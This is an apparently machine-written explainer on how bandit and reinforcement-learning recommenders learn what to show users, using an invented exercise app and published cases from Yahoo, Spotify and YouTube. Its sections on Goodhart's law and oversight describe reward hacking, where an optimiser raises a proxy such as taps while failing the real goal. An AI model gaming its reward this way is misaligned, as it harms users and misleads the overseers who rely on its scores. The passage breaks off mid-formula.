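# Systems that learn what to show people: how far their strategies can be predicted and overseen

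## What does it mean for an algorithm to discover a strategy for its users?

Many online services, including video feeds, advertising platforms, notification services and some chatbots, let an algorithm decide what each person sees. The algorithm tries different actions on many users, measures how they respond and does more of whatever scored well. An algorithm that adjusts its actions in this way to raise a measured score is an *optimiser*. Its engineers decide what it may do and what counts as success, but they do not specify how it should succeed. The patterns of behaviour it settles on have sometimes surprised them.

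### Five messages and a tap

An exercise app might send each user one message a day, chosen by software from five that a copywriter has written: a plain reminder, a training tip, praise for last week's workouts, a comparison with friends, and a warning that a run of active days is about to end. Each message is an *action*, and showing one message to one user once is an *exposure*. The choice depends on the *context*, which is whatever the company has on record about the user and the moment, such as recent workouts, past taps and the day of the week. The *policy* is the rule that turns a context into a choice. It can involve chance, for example by giving the praise a 70 per cent chance for a given user on a given day and splitting the rest among the other four messages.

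An hour later the company checks whether the user tapped the message. The result, one for a tap and zero for none, is the *reward*, and the optimiser is designed to raise its average. The company hopes that people will get fitter, but a phone cannot record that within the hour, so the company uses the tap as a *proxy*, a measurable reward that stands in for a goal it cannot measure directly.

The example is invented but typical. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes an experiment in which an algorithm picks one of four types of message using facts about the participant, such as their confidence in their own abilities. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) covers a marketplace with about five push messages, where a same-day reward favoured the messages that did worst on the outcome it stood in for. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) built the Decision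 Service, a general Microsoft system for choices like these. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, they remark that it is often hard to choose the context, actions and reward, which someone has to do before any learning starts.

### Four ways to tune the app

The simplest way to get a policy is for a person to write one, such as sending the warning to anyone with a run of seven days or more who has not exercised by six o'clock, and the plain reminder to everyone else. Anyone in the company can read such a rule and argue with it, but its author has to think of everything. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical video app whose hand-written rule is to play recent videos on whatever topic the user most often watches to the end. The rule does not account for boredom, and it provides no way to discover topics that the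 user would like but has not yet seen. Marketers who arrange messages by hand have a similar problem, because they cannot write a separate plan for every customer.

In an *A/B test*, people write the versions to be compared and use evidence from users to decide between them. The company assigns users at random to two versions of the app, say the old rule and one that sends praise on Mondays, and compares the average results. Random assignment balances the two groups, so the company can attribute a difference in outcomes to the change under test (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022, *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*). *A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023), a review of 141 studies, describes three phases. People first design the test by choosing a hypothesis, a sample of users, a duration and the measures to collect. They then run both versions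 on the live system. Finally, they evaluate the result and decide what to do next, such as rolling the new version out to everybody or designing another test.

A *contextual bandit* takes the person out of that loop. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and the problem of a gambler who must find the best of several arms by pulling them. For each context, the algorithm picks one action, observes the reward of that action only, and adjusts its policy. Some of its picks are *exploration*, in which it sends a message partly to learn about it, even though another currently looks better. The algorithm does not plan ahead, because it treats future contexts as unaffected by the messages it sends now.

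Agarwal and colleagues note that, with properly recorded exploration, a company can compare a billion policies using only as much data as it would collect for 21 A/B tests. Those policies "need not be deployed or even known ahead of time". A manager can read two versions of a rule before launch, but nobody can review a billion policies that way.

Full *reinforcement learning* also learns a policy from rewards, but it values an action partly for its effect on later situations. Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, describes it as learning behaviour that optimises a long-term measure over a sequence of steps. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) applies this description to a service with users, where the situation, or "state", is the user together with their history, and the link from one state to the next is the effect that a recommendation has on that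 person. The algorithm therefore learns partly from how its messages change people. In the exercise app, it might learn to hold praise back for a week because praise after a silence earns more taps over the following days.

Gilbert and colleagues find contextual bandits less worrying because a bandit cannot plan to manipulate someone over weeks, although it can still raise its reward in ways that do not serve the goal. That is fair for a single bandit, but suppose the company runs ten side by side and each month keeps those with the most taps. The monthly selection favours whatever lasting effects on users bring in taps, even though each bandit optimises only for the next tap. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show in simulation that an outer layer of selection can produce this effect in short-sighted learners.

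In 2022 Li called contextual bandits a "mature" technique, while fuller forms of reinforcement learning were only starting to appear in products. Many deployed systems fit neither description. Gilbert and colleagues report that many applications of the time combined predictive models, which engineers updated occasionally, with hand-written rules for acting on the predictions. In the exercise app, a model would estimate the chance of a tap for each of the five messages, a hand-written rule would send the message with the highest estimate, and the company would retrain the model every night on the day's records.

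This model helps determine the data it learns from, though its engineers might well say that it only predicts. The records contain responses only to the messages the model selected. If the training tip did badly in the first week, the app stops sending it, and no later record can correct the estimate. *Bandits for Recommender Systems* (Yan, 2022) describes the same loop in recommenders, which promote items that earned engagement before, while items that aren't shown continue to earn none. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) lists hidden feedback loops among the risks of running machine learning in products. So a ranking model retrained on its own click records is also an optimiser, because each version selects what to show and the next version shows more of what got clicks. It learns less well because it doesn't explore deliberately.

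### Patterns nobody wrote

Suppose the exercise app has run a contextual bandit for two months, and an analyst finds that the warning about a broken run now goes mostly to people whose workouts have suddenly stopped. They tap it more than anyone else, and many of them are ill or injured. No one at the company wrote a rule for these people or thought of them as a group. This is a *strategy*, meaning a regular pattern in a policy's behaviour that nobody wrote in explicitly.

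The learned pattern is a strategy because of its origin. A marketer could have written the same rule, and the same messages would have reached the same people, but then somebody would have had to think of the rule, and a colleague could have objected to it. The system instead formed the pattern through many small adjustments, without anyone having to think of it first, and nobody put it into words until the analyst did.

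An algorithm discovers a strategy when it arrives by trial and error at a pattern that raises its score. This doesn't imply intention, since the bandit only holds numbers that change in response to users' taps, and it doesn't imply harm. Most strategies are probably dull and welcome, such as showing tips to beginners and fewer comparisons to people who ignore them, and companies use optimisers to find these. In Gilbert and colleagues' video app, the learned policy could discover that people tire of a topic, which the hand-written rule could not.

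People still set the limits. The copywriter wrote the warning, and no strategy could have used it if it hadn't been on the menu. Someone also decided that a tap counts as success. According to Krueger and colleagues, the difficulty is that designers care which means an algorithm uses but specify only the ends. A chatbot that composes its own sentences has a far larger range of means than an algorithm that chooses among five messages.

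The line between algorithmic discovery and A/B testing is also a little blurred. A company that runs forty tests in a row, and each time keeps the slightly more anxious wording because it won, may end up with a tone that nobody would have approved at the start. Gilbert and colleagues use the term "human-driven RL" (reinforcement learning) for cases where a company's staff adjust the system in response to feedback, as an algorithm could have done. The drift is slower than with an algorithm, and a person approves every step.

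### The score, the rule and the side effects

Whether the designers could have predicted the warning strategy depends on what "predictable" means. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate key indicators of an AI system's performance and safety. This definition doesn't specify whether a designer is trying to anticipate the score the optimiser will reach, the rule it will follow, or its side effects on users.

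The score is usually the easiest thing to predict. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a passenger in a strange city cannot guess a single turn that a friend will take on the way to the airport, but still confidently expects to arrive. A weak chess player can likewise predict that a champion will win without predicting the moves. To make these predictions, it is enough to know the goal and trust the competence of the person pursuing it. The designers of the exercise app rely on the same reasoning when they predict that taps will rise. They may be wrong about the amount, or the contexts may hold too little information for any policy to do much better, but it is reasonable to expect an increase.

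The analogy is imperfect, though. The passenger wants to reach the airport and mostly doesn't care about the route. The company wants fitter users and uses taps only as a proxy, so it could predict the app's score correctly without knowing whether users will get fitter. The app's strategy also matters in itself, because it affects how people spend their evenings.

Forecasting the rule means knowing who will receive which message and when. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* shows how little an average reveals about this. It describes six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a simple calculation can forecast where each will do badly. Two others have patterns too tangled for a simple calculation to capture, if they have patterns at all. Similarly, a monthly report would show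 the same figure for two message policies that each get a tap on 12 per cent of exposures, even if one gets its taps evenly across users and the other largely from people at a low point.

How well designers can predict a system's strategy depends on when they try. Before the system has learned, there is no policy to inspect. Afterwards, engineers can give the policy any context and read off the probabilities, but there may be too many possible contexts to check, so someone has to guess which ones are worth trying. If the engineers don't think of injured users, for example, they won't check what the system shows them.

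The side effects are whatever the messages do to people beyond producing the reward. An injured runner taps the warning, feels guilty and goes running. Another user mutes the app. Even perfect knowledge of the rule would not reveal these effects, since a complete list of who received the warning does not show who ran on a bad ankle. Side effects can also feed back into the score. Krueger and colleagues point out that an algorithm judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing who its users are. If the people who find the messages annoying leave, the average tap rate of those who remain goes up, even if the messages are no better.

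So a designer can correctly forecast a ten per cent rise in taps and still foresee nothing about the injured users. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* concedes that predicting a system's complete behaviour is often impractical and sometimes pointless, since people use AI partly to get results they couldn't have produced themselves. A designer can reasonably aim instead to know in which situations, and for which people, the app is likely to do badly.

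### Oversight

A company that cannot predict what a system will do can still monitor it. *Oversight* means being able to notice what a system does, understand it and correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. It adds that an overseer can intervene well only with enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough influence over the system to act on it. If the overseer lacks that influence, the company has made them responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

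*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions. Two of them match this pair, since the overseer must have the power to change the outcome and must know when and how to act. The other two concern the person, who must be able to carry out their decisions and must want to reduce the risk. The last condition can fail in a business that relies on engagement, because an analyst whose bonus depends on taps has a reason not to look closely at who is tapping.

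A person cannot approve every message the exercise app sends, because there may be millions a day. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight stops or changes single outputs, systemic oversight works on aggregates over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. When an optimiser has many users, most oversight has to be systemic. A strategy is also hard to see without aggregates. One warning to one injured runner looks like an unlucky choice, and only a count across many messages shows that the app sends such warnings regularly.

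Such oversight does not seem to strictly require prediction, though *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites the view that predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control. A company can switch off a policy it never foresaw, and watching and correcting may be enough if the harm is slow, visible and reversible. But someone has to decide beforehand what to watch. On a dashboard that shows only taps, the warning strategy would look like a success. The company would notice the problem only if it also counted how many people muted the app, or asked those who had stopped exercising why they stopped.

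## How does a bandit decide who sees what, and how does it learn?

For every exposure, a contextual bandit observes the context, chooses what to show, receives a reward and updates its strategy. Li, Chu and colleagues stress in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) that it gets no feedback on the actions it didn't choose. If the exercise app sends someone the warning and she ignores it, the records don't show whether she would have tapped the training tip.

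A bandit explores because it has to gather its evidence through its own choices. Exploring usually gives up some reward, since the action that looks worse often is worse. A program that learns to recognise cats in photographs has an easier task, because people have labelled every photograph and the program can check any guess against the label.

*Regret* measures that cost. It is the total reward an algorithm could expect if it always chose the best action for each user, minus the total it can expect from the choices it really makes. Over T users:

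regret(T) = E[reward of the best actions] − E[reward of the chosen actions]

Nobody can compute regret on a live service, because nobody knows the best actions, but researchers use it to compare algorithms in theory and in simulations. Despite its name, regret measures only lost reward, so a policy can have zero regret and still annoy everyone who doesn't tap.

### Two messages and three rules

Suppose the company has sent message A, the training tip, to 100 users and message B, the warning about a broken run, to 100 others. Five people tapped A and nine tapped B. Which message should the next user get?

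A *greedy* rule sends B to everybody, because B has the higher tap rate so far. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can go wrong, using a simulation of three actions that succeed 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. The algorithm starts with an estimate of 50 per cent for each. If it tries the worst action first and succeeds twice, that action's estimate rises above the others, and the algorithm may never try the two better actions.

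*Epsilon-greedy* fixes this by adding some randomness. With probability 1 − ε it picks the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks at random from all of them. If ε is 10 per cent, B goes to 95 per cent of the next users and A to 5 per cent. Engineers like the rule because it is easy to build and they know in advance how much it will explore. But the random picks don't depend on the estimates. Russo and colleagues imagine a leading action with 600 successes in 1,000 tries, a second with 400 in 1,000 and a third with two in five tries. Epsilon-greedy explores the second and third equally often, although the second has almost no chance of being the best and the third still might be.

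An *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, gives each action a bonus for being uncertain and picks the highest total. In the simple version that Li and colleagues tested, the total is

estimated reward + α/√n

where n is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the action and α is a number that the engineers set. With α at 1, A scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and B scores 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. B therefore goes to the next user, and to the one after that. B's bonus shrinks with every exposure, and if its tap rate stays at nine per cent, A's total overtakes it after about 178 more users and A gets another try. There is no chance involved.

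*Thompson sampling* was proposed in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each message's true tap rate. This usually starts as a uniform distribution, written Beta(1,1), in which every rate from zero to 100 per cent is equally plausible. Each tap adds one to the first number and each exposure without a tap adds one to the second, so A now has Beta(6,96), with a mean of 5.9 per cent, and B has Beta(10,92), with a mean of 9.8 per cent. For each new user, the algorithm draws one random value from each distribution and sends the message with the higher value. B has the higher value about 86 per cent of the time, so roughly 86 of the next 100 users get B.

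That share equals the probability, given the data and the starting assumption, that B is the better message. The split changes automatically as evidence accumulates. Suppose the next 1,000 users arrive before the algorithm updates, and 140 get A while 860 get B. If 7 of the users who get A tap it and 77 of those who get B do, the algorithm then sends B to about 98 per cent of users.

If the true rates are five and nine per cent, each showing of A loses 0.04 taps on average. Epsilon-greedy at 10 per cent loses two taps per thousand users for as long as ε stays fixed. Thompson sampling loses between five and six in the first thousand, because four extra taps are weak evidence, and about one in the next. With well-chosen confidence intervals, the regret of UCB rules grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, which Li and colleagues note is the best rate possible for bandits without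 context. For a long time, UCB had the stronger theoretical support. Chapelle and Li then found, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, that Thompson sampling was "highly competitive" on simulated and real data, and called it surprisingly unpopular for a method so easy to implement.

An engineer who chooses the starting distribution for a new message also decides how many people it reaches on its first day, probably without thinking of it that way. If the copywriter adds a message C with no record, starting from a uniform distribution means assuming that about half of all users will tap it. C would win around nine draws in ten, and most users would get an untested message until its estimate fell. According to *Bandits for Recommender Systems*, the music service Deezer got better results by starting from Beta(1,99), which means assuming a rate of about one per cent.

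### Adding a context

So far the app has treated everyone alike. Now suppose an engineer adds one feature to the context: whether the user has exercised in the past week. Half of each message's exposures went to people who had exercised, and half to people who hadn't. The algorithm keeps a separate tally for each group and runs the same Thompson sampling on each.

| Users | Tapped A (tip) | Tapped B (warning) | Share of next users who get B |
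|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no context | 5 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 86% |
| Exercised this week | 4 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 22% |
| Did not exercise this week | 1 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 98% |

The warning now goes to almost everyone who has stopped exercising and to about a fifth of those who haven't. Nobody chose these proportions. The engineer added a column because the data were available, and the bandit calculated them from users' taps. The exercise app's injured users could come to receive their warnings in the same way, through a feature that doesn't mention injury.

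The evidence behind the split is also uneven. Among active users, A leads by only two taps, which could easily be luck, yet the bandit shows A to nearly four in five of them. The rest still get B, and their responses provide the data that would correct a mistake. A greedy rule would show A to all active users and so would not collect that data.

Separate tallies stop working when the context gets longer. Twenty yes-or-no features make over a million kinds of user, most of whom the app will never have seen. So practical systems fit a model that carries over what it learns from one user to similar ones. *LinUCB*, which Li and colleagues introduced, does this for upper confidence bounds. It describes the situation by a list of numbers x and presumes that each action a has a list of weights θₐ, so that multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up gives the expected reward. It then picks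 the action with the highest value of

xᵀθ̂ₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted reward, using weights θ̂ₐ estimated from past data. The second is the bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₐ accumulates the contexts in which the algorithm has already chosen action a, so the bonus is larger when a has rarely been shown to similar users. An article that a thousand young men have seen can still get a large bonus when the user is a retired woman. In a "hybrid" version, all actions share some of the weights, so clicks on one article also affect the estimates for others.

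### Yahoo's front page

Li and colleagues tried LinUCB on the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. The panel highlighted one article from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. During May 2009, Yahoo randomly selected a portion of visits, showed a random article on each, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. The researchers used one day of these records, about 4.7 million visits, to set each algorithm's parameters. They then compared the algorithms on about 36 million visits from a later week.

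The researchers tested the algorithms on records of past visits, though the experiment is often remembered as a live test. They replayed the records to each algorithm, kept the visits where its choice matched the article the visitor had actually seen, and skipped the rest. *PG-TS* (2018), which uses the same data, reports that the pool held about 20 articles at a time. A replay therefore keeps about one visit in 20.

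Yahoo had more than a thousand facts about each visitor, including sex, age band, location and past behaviour on its sites. The researchers reduced these to five numbers, which expressed how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups with similar tastes. They measured results as a multiple of the click rate from random choice. Epsilon-greedy without any context reached 1.60 and LinUCB reached 1.80, and this 12.5 per cent increase in clicks became the headline figure.

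Most of the gain, though, came from using information about the visitor, and relatively little from LinUCB's more sophisticated exploration. Without context, a UCB rule scored 1.59, no better than epsilon-greedy. Epsilon-greedy with the visitor features scored 1.77, and a plain UCB rule run separately in each of the five groups scored 1.78. Even always showing the article that turned out to have the highest overall click rate scored only 1.62. These scores are for visits on which the algorithm only uses what it has learned. On the visits reserved for learning, UCB beat epsilon-greedy by 1.57 to 1.33. The exploration method also mattered more when data were scarce. With a hundredth of the records, the hybrid LinUCB beat context-free epsilon-greedy by 20 per cent.

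The click rate of one article, which editors had picked, rose from 1.31 to 3.03 on the same scale once an algorithm chose its readers. The replay assumes that visits are independent of each other, so that the articles someone saw yesterday don't alter how they react today. That seems a fair approximation for a news panel over one week, but less so for a service that sends the same person messages every day.

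### Spotify's home page

Sixteen years later the basic loop had hardly changed. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a bandit that Spotify has run on its home page since March 2025. The page consists of shelves, which are rows of music or podcasts. The bandit picks a target mix of the two from a fixed list, and a separate ranking step fills the page with relevant shelves while staying close to that mix. Earlier methods based the mix on the user's previous 90 days of listening or on a company-wide target, so they did not adjust it to the time of day or week, even though the same person may want a podcast on a weekday morning and music on Saturday night.

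The context includes demographic facts, past listening, device type, the hour and the day of the week. The reward is one if the user streams anything from the page and zero otherwise. A neural network with two hidden layers predicts the chance of a stream for each mix. The policy is still epsilon-greedy, with ε at 1.5 per cent, so it usually picks the mix with the highest prediction. When it explores, it favours mixes near the user's usual one, because uniformly random mixes were too far from what people wanted and drew few streams to learn from.

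In an A/B test against the 90-day method, the rate at which podcasts on the page led to a stream rose by 36.6 per cent. The same rate for all content rose by 3.9 per cent, and total minutes streamed on Spotify rose by 1.3 per cent. Feijer and colleagues report no sample sizes or margins of error, so the smaller figures are hard to judge. They say the reward captures short-term engagement and leave long-term satisfaction to future work. Listeners may have wanted more podcasts, but the bandit would have made the same shift if people had clicked on them out of curiosity and regretted it a month later.

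### What production adds

Textbook bandits update after every user, but deployed ones mostly update in batches because collecting the records, retraining the model and releasing it takes time. Between updates, a UCB rule sends the same message to every user with the same context, since neither the estimates nor the bonuses change. Thompson sampling keeps drawing new values, so its choices still vary. *Bandits for Recommender Systems* describes a simulation at Yahoo in which UCB did better when updates arrived after 10 minutes, and Thompson sampling did better when they arrived after 30 or 60 minutes.

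Some rewards also take a long time to observe. A company that cares whether people still use its app in two months can't wait two months before each update. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) combines Thompson sampling with a model that predicts a long-term measure from early observations and revises the prediction as more arrive. The algorithm can then learn within days, but it is learning from a forecast. If a new item earns good early signals and bad late ones, the forecast will be too high until the late ones arrive.

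Then there is the matter of what to count. A video app can record likes, shares, comments, watch time and much else, and the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

score = a₁ × (predicted chance of a like) + a₂ × (predicted chance of a share) + …

Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, call this procedure "exceedingly common". They note that public accounts describe Facebook's and TikTok's systems this way, and that Twitter published its exact weights.

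Small changes in the weights can reverse a decision. Suppose that out of every 100 people who get the exercise app's warning, nine tap it and one mutes the app, while the training tip gets five taps and no mutes. If a tap counts +1 and a mute counts −3, the warning scores six and beats the tip, which scores five. If a mute counts −5, the warning scores only four and loses. The person who sets the mute penalty therefore determines which message wins, and may have chosen the number on a hunch.

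The short-video platforms that Jeunen and colleagues studied combine nine predicted signals. Staff had chosen weights that correlated with users coming back, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of A/B tests. The researchers replaced this process with an algorithm. They randomised the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks, and the algorithm learned which did best. Its target was a formula they had fitted to past experiments to track the company's long-term goals with less noise. In a two-week A/B test on 6.4 million users, the learned weights raised the target by 0.04 to 0.27 per cent and the number of heavy users by 0.07 to 0.30 per cent. The change in next-day retention was indistinguishable from zero. In a test on 10 million users of another platform, retention and time spent both rose slightly. People at the company still chose the long-term goals, but the algorithm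 now set the weights, such as how much a like counted relative to a share.

A careful operator also records a *propensity* with every exposure, which is the probability the policy gave to the action it chose. Analysts can use propensities to correct for lopsided data. On the day when 860 users got B and 140 got A, they can count each exposure of A about seven times (1/0.14) and each exposure of B about 1.2 times (1/0.86), so that each message's results represent all 1,000 users. A company can use the same method to estimate from old records how a new policy would do, as Spotify did to screen candidates before its A/B test.

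The system has to record the propensity when it makes each choice, because the policy will later change. The correction also needs some randomness in the policy. A UCB rule chooses its action with probability one, and no weighting can recover how a given kind of user would have responded to a message they never received. Very small propensities make the estimate unstable. If a policy had a one in a thousand chance of sending a message and the user tapped it, that tap counts a thousand times. Engineers therefore cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

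### Rewards that come later

Full reinforcement learning, unlike a bandit, also counts the rewards that follow an action. Take two messages in the exercise app. For every 100 exposures, praise earns nine taps at once and one more on the next message, while the training tip earns five at once and six on the next. A bandit prefers praise by nine to five. A reinforcement learner that counts later taps in full prefers the tip, by eleven to ten. If it counts them at half value, praise wins again, by 9.5 to 8. The factor by which later rewards shrink is the *discount factor*, written γ, and the sum that the algorithm tries to raise is

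R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the later ones.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known published example, a YouTube system that chose from millions of videos. A neural network kept each user's state as a list of numbers and updated it after each event. The policy turned the state into a probability for every video. The system learned with a method called REINFORCE, which raises the probability of each recommendation in a sequence in proportion to the reward that came after it. It counted only rewards within a span of 4 to 10 hours. The system was one of many sources of candidate videos, and a separate model ranked the candidates before users saw them.

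Chen and colleagues had to train their policy mostly on choices made by other recommenders on the site, with new data arriving every few hours. To show the danger, they simulated ten items worth 1 to 10 points, with an old policy that favoured the worst ones. A learner that doesn't correct for that bias ends up choosing each item in proportion to its value times its past exposure, so the best item gets 4.5 per cent of the choices, the same as the worst. If each example is weighted by the new policy's probability of making that choice divided by the old policy's, the learner settles on the best item.

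YouTube had no logged propensities to divide by, because the team didn't control many of the other recommenders and some of them were deterministic. So the network learned to estimate the old probabilities from the records. The team also left out the part of the correction that accounts for a new policy leading users into different states from the old one, because it makes the estimates wildly unstable. The algorithm therefore gave credit for later rewards but mostly didn't account for how changes to its policy would alter the states it encountered. This design is weak evidence either way on whether optimizing for later rewards leads a recommender to change its users. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the same approach and multiplies the correction over several consecutive steps.

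YouTube explored by always recommending some of the most probable videos and drawing the rest at random from a longer list of likely ones. It ruled out epsilon-greedy because a video drawn at random from millions could well be inappropriate. YouTube gave its chosen policy to 5 per cent of users and trained on their data, which raised that group's watch time by 0.07 per cent.

When the team added the correction for old data, the share of suggestions from outside the most-suggested videos nearly tripled. Watch time did not change significantly, but people watched 0.53 per cent more videos. A further change, which accounted for YouTube showing a whole page of videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains can't be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

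The measures of success also changed. Chen and colleagues treated an increase in the number of videos watched as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". The page-level change then reduced that number by 0.16 per cent, but they still counted the change as an improvement because watch time had gone up.

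## Why can the designers not foresee what it will do?

The engineers who build an optimiser know exactly how it learns, because they chose the update rule, but they do not know what data it will learn from. The data depend partly on luck and partly on what the system shows, and users, rival programs and occasionally attackers change their behaviour in response.

### An unlucky start

Suppose two messages have true tap rates of 10 and 12 per cent. A purely greedy learner shows each one to 10 users, then always sends whichever has the higher tap rate so far. The better message gets no taps from its 10 users with probability 0.88¹⁰, or about 28 per cent. The worse one gets at least one tap with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Both happen in about 18 per cent of runs. The app then never sends the better message again, because that message's estimated tap rate is zero and the other's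 always stays above zero.

This is *path dependence*, in which the same code, running on the same population, produces different results because of chance events early on. The company sees only one run, so if its records show that nobody tapped a message in ten tries, it cannot tell from those records whether the message was bad or just unlucky.

A longer trial can still leave a greedy learner stuck on the worse message. If each message is first shown to 100 users, the chance that the better one gets no taps falls to about three in a million, but the learner can also get stuck when the better message has some taps and trails the other. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved in *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) that the probability of abandoning the better option is at least proportional to the gap between the true rates, even after many initial trials.

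Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) show in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that a greedy learner can get stuck for good if there is a *decoy*, a mistaken account of the options that makes a worse one look best but correctly predicts that option's own results. The learner keeps choosing the worse option and never gets data that contradict the mistake. Variety among users can prevent this, because a message that looks wrong for one kind of user may still go to another, and a model that applies what it learns across users can then correct itself. They find that greedy learning "can go either way" when the learner also sees context, such as the kind of user.

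Exploration is the usual remedy. Under epsilon-greedy with ε at 10 per cent, a dropped message still goes to 5 per cent of users. If the dropped message is the better one, about 50 of the next 1,000 users see it, and the chance that all of them ignore it is about 0.2 per cent. Once the algorithm has found the better message, exploring loses only one tap per thousand users. Being stuck with the worse message loses 20 per thousand, or 3.6 when averaged over all runs.

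It is also slow. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, give a rule of thumb that telling two options apart takes about 1/gap² observations. A gap of two percentage points therefore takes about 2,500 observations, and at 50 observations per thousand users, the dropped message could need 50,000 users. Slivkins and colleagues add that the users who receive the worse option are worse off mainly for the benefit of later users, which some people would consider unfair.

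Exploration doesn't make the outcome predictable either. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, gave Thompson sampling two options that both succeed half the time, and simulated 20,000 runs of 5,000 users each. In some runs the first option went to almost nobody and in others to almost everybody. The reward is the same either way, but if the options are two equally good videos, the split matters a great deal to the people who made them. *Thompson sampling* (2026) proves for a general version of the algorithm that, in the long run, an option's share of users is predictable if the option is the single best or clearly worse than the best, and unpredictable if the option ties for best.

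How predictable the outcome is depends partly on the algorithm. Kalvit and Zeevi show that the standard upper confidence bound rule splits users about evenly between tied options, and that the split becomes more certain as the number of users grows. Chen and Lu prove that, in the worst case, this kind of steadiness requires higher regret. They measure unpredictability by the standard deviation, between runs, of the number of users who get an option. For any algorithm that learns at all, the worst-case product of this standard deviation and the regret is at least of the order of T^1.5 for T users. With 10,000 users, and ignoring constants, that is at least a million. An algorithm with the lowest possible regret, around 100 lost taps, therefore has variation on the scale of all 10,000 users. If the company is willing to lose 1,000 taps, the variation can fall to about 1,000 users.

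Probably few companies make that trade knowingly, but medical researchers have a reason to. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) points out that epsilon-greedy and standard Thompson sampling may learn different policies when researchers repeat a trial, because a tiny change in the estimates can change which option looks best. Several recent trials therefore use a modified version of Thompson sampling that learns similar policies each time if the trial is large enough.

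### Selecting on a proxy

Even a system with perfect data and no bad luck can surprise its designers if they reward the wrong thing. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Imagine that the exercise app's copywriter uses software to produce 1,000 messages. For 990 of them, the tap rate is a fair guide to how much exercise follows, and none gets above 10 per cent. The other ten look like notes from a friend. They get a tap rate of 15 per cent, but nobody exercises afterwards. If the company keeps the 500 messages with the highest tap rates, 2 per cent of them are misleading. If it keeps the top 100, 10 per cent are, and if it keeps the top ten, all of them are. Stricter selection by tap rate therefore raises the share of misleading messages, even though the tap rate is a fair guide for 99 per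 cent of the messages produced.

A careful designer would have checked beforehand whether taps go with exercise. The check would have passed because it uses ordinary messages, but the optimiser moves towards whatever scores unusually well, where taps may no longer go with exercise. Engineers call it *reward hacking* when an optimiser raises the reward in a way that does not serve the goal. The exceptional cases can also be a small group of users. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* describes a real case, a marketplace where the same-day reward favoured the worst messages.

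Strong selection on a proxy can still help users. Suppose a message's tap rate is the sum of its usefulness and its catchiness, which are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of the winning message's lead in taps then comes from usefulness, so users gain half as much as the tap rates suggest, and testing more messages still helps them. This case differs from the last one in the rare messages with very high scores, and designers usually have little data on those before launch.

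Gilbert and colleagues trace reward hacking to how designers define the reward. For instance, a site such as Twitter can reward time spent on it, but its users presumably aren't trying to maximise that time.

### The model changes its own data

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic app that recommends a quiet road can fill it with cars. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict.

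In their framework, each model θ produces its own data, written D(θ), because people respond to the decisions based on it. Retraining then fits the next model to data that the last one helped to create:

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest error on D(θₜ)

Retraining settles if it reaches a model that best fits the data that model itself produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. They prove that retraining reaches one when small changes to the model change the data only slightly and the error measure is smooth and bowl-shaped. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle.

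Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses watch time as an example. A platform gives prominent places to videos with high predicted watch time, and people watch prominent videos for longer. In simple form,

actual watch time = s + β × predicted watch time

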